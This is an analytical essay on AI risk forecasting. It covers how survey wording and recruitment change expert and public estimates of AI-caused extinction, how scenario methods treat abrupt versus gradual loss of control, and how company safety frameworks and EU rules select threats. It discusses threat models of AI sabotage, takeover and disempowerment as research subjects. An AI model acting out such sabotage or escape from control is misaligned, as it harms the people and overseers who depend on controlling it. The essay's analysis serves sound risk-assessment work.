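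The survey also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely to have become feasible, and the other half gave its probability by fixed dates. The 50% point for tasks was 17 years away with the first form and 34 with the second. In the raw answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median time until the chance reached 50% was 20 years, but people who estimated the chance in 20 years gave a median of only 30%. Grace and colleagues couldn't tell which form was more accurate and weighted them equally, so the 2047 figure combines two quite different forecasts.

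Analysts' choices also change the estimates. Adamczewski merged the task and occupation answers and took medians where Grace and colleagues had averaged, which put the 50% date at 2073. Averaging the raw answers would be useless. The mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation is about 784,000 years, presumably because a few people entered enormous numbers. He also found that other writers had reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date, so most readers of the coverage probably know only the task date, which is earlier.

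All these forecasts are now old, but later surveys can't simply replace them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts. In spring 2026 their median date for AGI was 2050, three years later than the earlier estimate of 2047, even though the panel's definition left out physical work and should have been easier to meet. The 2050 date also assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. After allowing for the other 20%, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving is somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

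Both the question and the respondents had changed since 2023, so the results don't show that experts had grown more sceptical. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model that completed three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, close to the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. A different group can also give a very different date. Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, who were roughly junior AI professionals, expected "high-level machine intelligence" (AI Impacts' name for the task milestone) by 2030.

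### Four questions about extinction

Each researcher in the 2023 survey answered one of the first three questions below, and nearly all answered the fourth.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
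| The same, because people are unable to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of AI that can do every task is "extremely bad", for example extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The third outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate is twice as high. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey also had a gap in the same direction. Naming a cause seems to have raised the estimate, just as mentioning a Californian earthquake raised estimates of the probability of a flood in Tversky and Kahneman's study.

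The mean answer to the fourth question was little more than half that of the first. It should, if anything, have been higher, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and respondents had to assume that the AI would exist. They also had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and assigning some probability to the good outcomes may have lowered their estimates for the bad ones.

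In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author defends the headline figure of at least 5%. Almost everyone answered two of these questions, and people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as the whole group, so a worried minority can't have produced the figure. This is a good answer to the charge of a biased sample. But some respondents gave very high probabilities, which made the means in the first three rows roughly two to three times the medians. A journalist could truthfully report either 5% or 16% from the same answers.

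The answers also don't show which catastrophe respondents had in mind. Some wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and AI Impacts suspects that "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. A researcher who fears abrupt loss of control and one who fears gradual loss of human influence could both answer 10% to the first question.

These estimates hardly changed in response to new evidence. The mean answer to the first question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, while the forecast date for automating every task became 13 years earlier.

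### One in 20 or one in 15 million

A study of the public found a much larger wording effect. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the 2022 existential risk tournament introduced in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The graduates' median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities written as odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These were lower than the earlier medians by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively, or nearly six orders of magnitude.

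AI's share of the total risk changed little with the answer format. The median estimate for AI was two fifths of the median for all threats when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. People seem to have had some idea of how AI compared with other threats, but almost no idea of how large any of them was.

The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples. Asking for percentages may lead people to choose a number between 1 and 100, and listing a 1-in-10-million event may lead them to choose an estimate near that probability. To separate these effects, the Institute would need four groups to test each form of answer with and without examples.

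AI Impacts thinks that changing the form of the question would not lower AI researchers' 5% estimate as drastically as it lowered college graduates'. It argues that the effect has been found only once, and that somebody who believed the chance was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. The rounding argument assumes that people have a definite number in mind before they read the question. The college graduates apparently didn't, since their median was 5% in one form and a tiny fraction of 1% in the other. A better argument from AI Impacts is that researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers, even though they had presumably come across other rare risks. But they may have thought about AI more because they were already worried about it, and only a trial with researchers would settle the matter.

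### Four months of argument

The tournament put the same questions to 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute, the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%, an eightfold difference.

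In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that participants exchanged arguments for four months, with bonuses for persuading others, but neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when a forecast is so long-range that nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

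Some participants later said they were discouraged by the format, in which they wrote to mostly anonymous teammates and often waited days for a reply. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive exchange with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, gives a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours each on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

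Prior beliefs therefore matter a great deal even when the format is fixed, and so does recruitment. The tournament's experts and superforecasters came partly from different social circles. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Track records haven't resolved the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 tournament questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6%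 for experts. Experts did better on these AI questions, but over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much risk they predicted.

The Institute also put the superforecasters' forecasts of computing prices and spending into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when AI will transform the economy. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the model gave earlier dates than the superforecasters gave when they answered directly. The difference may reflect Cotra's own assumptions in the model, which the superforecasters may have rejected.

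### What counts as a catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel a set of questions about AI risk. The answers, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depended heavily on the size of the disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median estimate by 2050 was 1% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 5% if it progressed rapidly. For the same catastrophe by 2100, the estimates were 2% and 10%.

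The fivefold difference in experts' estimates between slow and rapid progress reflects the substance of the questions, which describe different worlds, rather than their wording. The threshold for harm, however, affects which group seems more worried. Superforecasters were less worried than experts in 2022, but they gave the smaller event a higher probability than the experts did, at 70%. The threshold probably also affects which threats rank first. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, but they would presumably have ranked the causes differently if asked about the death of a tenth of humanity.

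Counting deaths also excludes gradual loss of human influence, which might kill nobody within any five-year period. An expert who considered this loss almost certain could therefore still answer 0%, but would have given a high probability in response to AI Impacts' questions about "disempowerment".

Readers can misinterpret a question even when the respondents understood it. The panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each best matched actual progress. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as a 23% chance. The critic titotal objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two people who are 51% and 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress should both answer 30%. The Institute later changed its wording, according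 to a note in its *Introducing LEAP*.

These details disappear once a figure becomes news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm in September 2026 when millions of people learned that AI researchers were discussing odds of 10%, 20% and more. A figure of 10% could be the panel's estimate of mass death by 2100 after rapid progress, or the 2023 researchers' estimate of extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, with no date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher median of 70% among 89 people who had just attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had chosen to attend, and their estimates were conditional on nothing impeding AI development.

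### Who wrote the list

Different wordings changed these estimates by factors of between two and several hundred thousand, but they could hardly add a threat, because the organisers had written the list beforehand. AI Impacts had researchers rate eleven worrying scenarios. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups having tools such as engineered viruses. The ranking is ambiguous because respondents may have rated a scenario highly for being likely or for being terrible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Repeated rounds can refine the ratings, but the result is still a ranking of those 24 risks. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's earlier survey also used outcomes drawn up in advance.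 How finely the organisers divide the list matters too, as the experiments on unpacking showed.

An open question avoids this. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey in which about 300 Americans named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. About 24% included AI, up from about 7% in an earlier round, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). The wording stayed the same, so here the threats people listed changed with what they had seen and heard between rounds.

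Open answers take time to read and sort, and Rethink Priorities left such a question out of its large survey because of the cost. The cost would be modest for a panel of a few hundred experts, and the Institute has already built some of its answer lists from panelists' own words. The Institute could ask half the panel to name the AI catastrophes that worry them before showing them any list, and ask the other half to rate a list straight away. If the first group often named gradual loss of human influence but the second group's list left it out, the omission would reflect the organisers' choices rather than the experts' views.

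## One set of assumptions about AI put through four methods

No published study has put the same beliefs about AI through a two-axis workshop, a morphological table, a cross-impact matrix and a probability chain. The example below does so on a scale small enough to check by hand, to show where a threat can enter or drop out of the analysis. The example and all its numbers are invented, so it can't be used to estimate how likely any catastrophe is.

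Suppose a small team advising a government settles on four factors, each with two possible states in 2035.

| Factor | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | fast | slow |
| Rivalry between the leading countries | intense | restrained |
| Oversight of AI | weak | strong |
| Delegation of decisions to AI | broad | limited |

That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The team believes that intense rivalry speeds up progress and weakens oversight. They also believe that fast progress leads people to delegate broadly, which weakens oversight a little more because officials get out of practice at checking.

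If an abrupt loss of control happens, the team expects it in a world with fast progress, intense rivalry, weak oversight and broad delegation. It expects a gradual loss of human influence in a world with slow progress, weak oversight and broad delegation, regardless of rivalry. This is a simplification, since either loss could happen in other worlds.

### Six possible pairs of axes

An intuitive-logics workshop would build its four stories on two of the four factors, which can be paired in six ways. People who follow AI news would probably choose progress and rivalry. Abrupt loss of control then fits easily into the quadrant with fast progress and intense rivalry. Gradual loss of control needs weak oversight and broad delegation, neither of which is on an axis. Whoever writes the two slow-progress stories may add both or write about something else.

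If the axes are oversight and delegation, one quadrant has weak oversight and broad delegation, and somebody has to write a story about it. That story may still not be about gradual loss of control. Abrupt loss also needs weak oversight and broad delegation, and these axes don't fix progress or rivalry, so a writer who finds a sudden takeover more exciting can write about that instead.

Workshop manuals narrow the choice a little. Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-Factorial Scenarios*, quote a rule from a 2011 book by Wright and Cairns. If the group finds any quadrant implausible, the two factors are not independent, and the group can merge them and bring in another. The team in the example finds limited delegation implausible when progress is fast, and strong oversight implausible when rivalry is intense. The rule therefore rejects two pairs, progress with delegation and rivalry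 with oversight. It doesn't help the team choose among the other four pairs, only one of which has both oversight and delegation on its axes. Koessler and Schuett likewise complain that scenario analysis in general offers no guidance on how to choose and combine driving forces, so the result depends largely on what the participants know.

Two workshops with the same axes may still differ. *Practicing the scenario axes technique*, an ethnographic study of professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, found that they used axes in three ways, as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" and a "foundation".

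Roth and colleagues also object that the two ends of an axis often don't exclude each other or cover every possibility. They took a published matrix on digital transformation and treated each of its four axis ends as a separate yes-or-no factor. This gave 16 combinations, 12 of which the matrix had left out. Not all 12 are serious omissions, because one is a world where none of the four factors applies. But the objection holds for the AI example, where delegation might be broad in companies and limited in the armed forces. The team has to record such a world as either broad or limited, and the problem recurs in every method that uses its list of states.

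### Nine combinations with nothing to rank them

For the morphological table, the team rules out the two pairings it judged implausible: fast progress with limited delegation, and intense rivalry with strong oversight. Each pairing appears in four of the 16 combinations, and one combination contains both, so 16 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 9 remain.

| | Intense rivalry, weak oversight | Restrained rivalry, weak oversight | Restrained rivalry, strong oversight |
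|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress, broad delegation** | abrupt loss | neither | neither |
| **Slow progress, broad delegation** | gradual loss | gradual loss | neither |
| **Slow progress, limited delegation** | neither | neither | neither |

Gradual loss is now plainly on the list, where it has two places and abrupt loss has one. It has two because the team defined it without reference to rivalry. If the team had not included rivalry as a factor, each threat would have had one place, so the extra place doesn't mean that gradual loss is twice as likely.

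Nine stories are too many for most readers, so a team has to select a few. Of the 126 ways to choose four, 35 (28%) include neither version of gradual loss. Real teams don't choose at random, though. When the Government Office for Science had 13 combinations left, experts voted for a diverse and informative set of five. A similar vote could keep gradual loss because it differs from the other stories, or drop it because little seems to happen in it.

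The bans matter at least as much as the vote. Suppose one team member argues that officials will delegate broadly only to AI that is improving fast. If the others agree to ban the combination of slow progress and broad delegation, six combinations remain and both versions of gradual loss disappear. The Centre for Future Generations narrowed the misalignment scenarios in a similar way when it excluded worlds with neither a solution to alignment nor automated AI research.

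### A single score that decides the matter

For cross-impact balance, the team scores how each state affects the other factors. In the matrix below, a positive score favours the first state of the column's factor (fast, intense, weak or broad), and the second state gets the opposite score.

| Influence of | Progress | Rivalry | Oversight | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +1 | 0 | +2 |
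| Slow progress | | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intense rivalry | +2 | | +2 | +1 |
| Restrained rivalry | −1 | | −2 | 0 |
| Weak or strong oversight | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| Broad delegation | 0 | 0 | +1 | |
| Limited delegation | 0 | 0 | −1 | |

The scores are opposite because *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) recommends that the scores for one state's influence on all the states of another factor add up to zero. This is only a convention, since the paper also shows that adding the same number to all of those scores doesn't change the result. For example, +2 and −2 are equivalent to +4 and 0.

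Progress and rivalry affect each other, and nothing else affects either. Fast progress and intense rivalry favour each other, as do slow progress and restrained rivalry. Any scenario that mixes the two, such as fast progress with restrained rivalry, therefore fails.

If progress is fast and rivalry intense, broad delegation scores 2 + 1 = 3, and weak oversight then also scores 2 + 1 = 3. The only consistent scenario under these conditions combines broad delegation with weak oversight, and the team associates it with abrupt loss of control.

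If progress is slow and rivalry restrained, the total for delegation is zero, so broad and limited delegation tie and both pass. The total for oversight is −2 + 1 = −1 with broad delegation and −2 − 1 = −3 with limited delegation. Both totals favour strong oversight, so there are two more consistent scenarios, one with broad delegation and one with limited delegation.

Gradual loss is missing from these three scenarios. With restrained rivalry, only its weak oversight makes it inconsistent, and this depends on the team's score of −2, which reflects its belief that governments with less reason to race will find room to regulate. Another team might argue that governments under no pressure won't bother. If it changed the −2 to 0, the total for oversight under broad delegation would become +1, which favours weak oversight. Slow progress, restrained rivalry, weak oversight and broad delegation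 would then form a consistent scenario, replacing the one with strong oversight and broad delegation. With a score of −1, weak and strong oversight would tie and both scenarios would be consistent.

The result also depends on how the analyst treats ties. Weimer-Jehle calls a scenario "marginal" if it passes with a tie on at least one factor, as both slow-progress scenarios do. Analysts normally accept marginal scenarios, and *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses the same rule. An analyst who rejected ties would keep only the scenario with abrupt loss.

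Gradual loss under intense rivalry fails on both progress and rivalry, with the larger shortfall on progress. An analyst who repairs the worst failure first would change progress from slow to fast, which turns the gradual-loss scenario into the abrupt-loss one. This makes some sense, because the team believes that a race speeds up AI. But changing both failing factors at once produces fast progress with restrained rivalry, which also fails, and further repairs go round in a loop. Weimer-Jehle points out that the repair rules all find the same consistent scenarios but can produce different loops, so reading the sequence of repairs as a forecast would be a mistake.

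The zeros in this matrix are as open to doubt as the nonzero scores. Oversight is given no effect on anything else, although strong oversight might well limit delegation. Scoring that influence at a single point would break the tie and remove the scenario with strong oversight and broad delegation, leaving two scenarios.

### Which loss is more likely?

For the probabilistic method, the team estimates each step on the assumption that the steps above it have happened.

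| Step | Abrupt loss of control | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | fast: 50% | slow: 50% |
| Rivalry | intense: 70% | either state |
| Oversight | weak: 60% | weak: 30% |
| Delegation | broad: 80% | broad: 50% |
| The loss occurs | 20% | 5% |
| **Product** | **3.4%** | **0.4%** |

Abrupt loss comes out about nine times as likely. None of the other methods gives such a ranking, and Jackson and colleagues note that the field has few systematic ways of comparing the importance of AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science left likelihood out of its 2026 scenarios, arguing that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but a department that can prepare for only one of the two threats still has to rank them, and without numbers it may choose whichever is described more vividly.

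Most of the ninefold gap comes from the last step, where the team estimated 20% for abrupt loss and 5% for gradual loss. The team has the least evidence for these two estimates. The conditions for abrupt loss have a probability of 16.8% and those for gradual loss 7.5%, a ratio of only 2.2.

The calculation for gradual loss also leaves out the possibility that people lose influence gradually in a fast-moving world that escapes an abrupt loss of control. If the chance of that is also 5%, it adds 0.168 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.7%, and the total rises from 0.4% to 1.0%. A government that ignored anything below 1% would drop the threat after the first calculation and narrowly keep it after the second.

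These estimates conflict with the morphological table. The table ruled out strong oversight under fast progress and intense rivalry, but the team's 60% estimate for weak oversight leaves strong oversight a 40% chance under those conditions. The team also gives limited delegation a 20% chance where the table ruled it out. If the table were right, the oversight and delegation steps would both be certain, and the probability of abrupt loss would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 7%, about twice the team's figure. A real team could easily miss such a conflict, particularly since Touzet and colleagues find that scenario building and risk quantification for AI often develop separately.

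### A loss without an end point

To estimate the last step for gradual loss, the team must know what would count as the loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that humanity's loss of control is often a gradual accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational. No single delegation is obviously the catastrophe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for research to define gradual disempowerment formally, even for military AI alone. If the team can't agree on an end point, it can't fill in the last row, and the threat drops out of the probability table but keeps its two places in the morphological table.

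*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does offer an end point, permanent human disempowerment, which it defines as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules. The team would have to explain separately why people lose their influence and why they can't get it back. The definition is clear, but nobody could confirm in 2035 that a loss was permanent, so a forecaster needs an observable proxy.

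The choice of event matters a good deal. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the definition of existential catastrophe used in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI: extinction, or a collapse in which annual world output stays below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A prosperous world run entirely by AI would not count, although Sienicki and Sienicki say that disempowerment is possible amid material prosperity.

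The participants also answered a question closer to loss of influence. They gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force determining the future, and to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. So forecasters can answer a question about lost influence once somebody has written one. The answers don't supply the missing 5%, however, because a sudden takeover or a transfer of power that people welcomed would also count.

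### The four results side by side

| Method | What the team gets | What happens to gradual loss | What gets most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive logics | four stories | depends on the axes and the writers | contrasts between the two chosen factors |
| Morphological analysis | nine unranked combinations | appears twice | the range of what the team hasn't ruled out |
| Cross-impact balance | three consistent scenarios | absent, but returns if one score changes | arrangements that sustain themselves |
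| Probabilistic methods | 3.4% and 0.4% | ranks far below abrupt loss, or drops out | events with a clear sequence and end point |

Some of these differences would remain whatever the team believed. With two axes, the writers always have to decide how to treat the other two factors. A morphological table doesn't rank the combinations that remain, and a chain of probabilities has to end in an event. But the team chose the axes, the score of −2 and the estimate of 5%, and different choices could have reversed the results for gradual loss even with the same methods.

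Most of the difference between nine combinations and three comes from the inputs, rather than from a stricter rule for discarding combinations. If the team enters only the two beliefs behind its bans in the matrix (fast progress favours broad delegation, and intense rivalry favours weak oversight) and sets every other score to zero, cross-impact balance keeps exactly the nine combinations that survived the bans. If the team instead turns all four of the matrix's scores of 2 or −2 into bans, rather than banning only two pairs, four combinations survive, including all three of the consistent scenarios. The fourth has fast progress, restrained rivalry, strong oversight and broad delegation, and cross-impact balance rejects it because of two scores of only one point.

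This counts as a method effect if the extra scores were opinions the team already held and the blank matrix only prompted people to state them, because the evidence was then the same. If people made up scores to fill the cells, the method added new evidence. Kurniawan reduced that problem by taking his scores from a recorded discussion.

The example can't show how often changing one score changes a real result, because its numbers are invented and could be chosen to produce that effect. In the real cases, changing one score would not have made Kurniawan's Telephone scenario consistent, but changing the scorers altered one finding of the larger climate study. A team has to vary its scores to find out which of its own results are this fragile.

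The example also favors gradual loss more than the British government, the Centre for Future Generations and the Ottawa workshop did, because it makes delegation a separate factor. Without delegation, the example would have eight combinations, none of which would record whether people had handed over too many decisions. A writer could still add that to a story, as writers did in all three projects, but no ban or score could add it. The results of all four methods could then agree without anyone noticing that it was missing.

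## What explains the AI threats listed in company frameworks and EU rules

Some threat portfolios affect which tests companies run and which models they release. Three leading developers publish theirs as safety frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the safeguards the company plans to apply when a model reaches one.

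Two public documents cover similar topics. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence to inform governments but sets no rules.

| Document | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
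|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | under research | yes | removed in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, "exploratory" |
| EU code | yes | yes | yes | not a separate risk | yes |
| International report | yes | yes | yes | not a separate risk | yes |

Only biological and chemical weapons have a full entry in every row. Automated AI research has its own entry only in the company frameworks, mainly as a route to other dangers. Anthropic includes it because AI that can speed up its own development could make all the other threats arrive very quickly.

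"Loss of control" also means different things in different rows. Anthropic's entry covers AI sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Google DeepMind sets a lower bar, which a model reaches when the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that even the two definitions with the broadest backing differ. The EU code doesn't necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while the 2025 edition of the international report required there to be no clear path to regaining control.

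Gradual loss of human influence does not appear in any of the company frameworks or among the EU code's named risks. The international report comes closest, with a section on human autonomy that covers people's growing reliance on AI when they make decisions.

### What the documents disclose about their methods

| Document | Stated basis for the list | What it doesn't disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | large and likely damage, a clear role for AI, a check against history, and lesser factors such as a lack of early warning | which threats the company rejected and how it rated them |
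| OpenAI | risks must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable | how the company found its candidates |
| Google DeepMind | "early research", drawing on internal taxonomies, staff expertise and outside work | criteria other than severity, and rejected candidates |
| EU code | features such as high velocity, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal | how the drafters got from these features to four named risks |
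| International report | emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities | a procedure for choosing among such risks |

None of these documents describes a workshop, morphological table, cross-impact matrix or panel procedure that produced its list, so outsiders cannot tell whether a different method would have added a threat. Anthropic, which gives the fullest criteria, says it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage and sometimes reasons informally.

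The criteria for keeping a threat are easier to examine. OpenAI requires a threat to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Gradual loss of human influence could be plausible and net new, and it would meet the last criterion despite being slow, because it would be irremediable. But no test of a model can show how far a government has come to depend on it, so the threat isn't measurable, and OpenAI's criteria would exclude it even if everyone at the company thought it likely. It may also fail on severity because it might not kill anyone, which is also why surveys that count deaths miss it.

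The treatment of persuasion shows how much the rule matters. OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, then dropped it for not meeting the criteria, without saying which one it failed. The company added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Google DeepMind similarly argues that harm from manipulation would come more slowly and that society could defend itself, but it treats this as a reason for less costly security and keeps the threat on its list. The two companies seem to agree on the facts and differ over what a framework is for.

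### Harms that build on one another

Three academic accounts describe threats that these lists mostly lack. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. She started from harms that writers on AI ethics had already discussed, including manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, and used ideas about complex systems to work out how they might combine.

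In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues start instead by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. Part of their answer is that these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI can replace people in those roles, institutions have less reason to look after them. Losses in one system also worsen losses in the others. For instance, a company that no longer needs workers may use its profits to lobby against the laws that protect them. This account rests on an argument about incentives and doesn't require an AI system that seeks power.

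*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the most explicit derivation. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, first assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents don't pursue goals without limit. He then claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that their interaction will make them much worse, and that the result will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. His list of harms builds on an existing division into misuse, accidents and systemic effects. It consists of four kinds of misuse (cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons), accidents, and two systemic harms, one of which is lower wages and higher unemployment.

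The second claim is that the seven harms would do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Any of the 21 pairs among them might interact. A framework that assesses capabilities one by one can miss the extra damage from these interactions, and may also miss the sum of the separate damages. If each harm would cost $40 billion alone, none would reach OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions, but together they would cost $280 billion even if they didn't interact.

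Bales aims only to show that this catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. He gives no probability and deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as strengthening cyber defence, so a government can't use his argument to rank this threat against others. He also concedes that the number of harms depends on how one divides them, since disinformation spread on Monday and on Tuesday could count as two harms. Splitting a branch of a fault tree raises the same problem.

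Bales's model also has a gap. It assumes a world without insatiable agents or very rapid change, which makes the abrupt loss of control described in company frameworks unlikely. Bales says he chose these assumptions to study a neglected possibility, but anyone who used only his model would miss as much as he is trying to add.

The two groups of lists probably differ largely because they start from different points. Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. This works if the danger lies in what one model can do, but people could also lose their influence through thousands of ordinary products, none of which crosses any threshold.

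Stix and colleagues placed 12 loss-of-control scenarios on a chart of severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy. They say in a footnote that their methodology put human disempowerment out of scope because it is uncertain. Their report does have a category for human extinction, which is hardly more certain but is easier to place at the end of both axes.

### Five explanations and their predictions

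Several things could explain why the official lists have so much in common. More than one explanation may be true, but each implies that different things would change a list.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Elicitation method | groups with different procedures reach different lists from similar evidence |
| Evidence | threats enter or leave the list when important findings arrive |
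| Ease of measurement | threats with good tests get full entries, while the rest wait |
| Copying between institutions | later lists follow earlier ones, including in arbitrary details |
| Legal or commercial purpose | one organisation has different lists for different audiences |

Elicitation method is the hardest of the five explanations to assess, because the institutions don't disclose how they generated their candidate threats. The documents and their revisions contain more evidence about the other four. The treatment of persuasion fits what the elicitation explanation predicts if the criteria for keeping threats count as part of the method.

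### When new evidence arrived

A randomised trial in 2026 tested one of the most widely shared threat models, in which AI helps people with little training to make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

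The trial was weak evidence of safety. Only about nine people finished, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from AI on completion rates. The researchers also pooled the results from individual tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models were also old by the time the results came out.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy still lists AI that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make known chemical or biological weapons. In May, the company had revised a separate threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that change was meant to track the threat more closely and doesn't mention the trial. Keeping the entry for novices was reasonable given how little the trial could rule out, but it means the list didn't change after the best experiment on the subject.

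The evidence on cyberattacks supports the opposite conclusion. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but that share has barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

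In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. "Critical" is the higher of the two levels in its framework. The company slowed Astra's release as a result, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But the finding only changed a risk level within a category that OpenAI already had.

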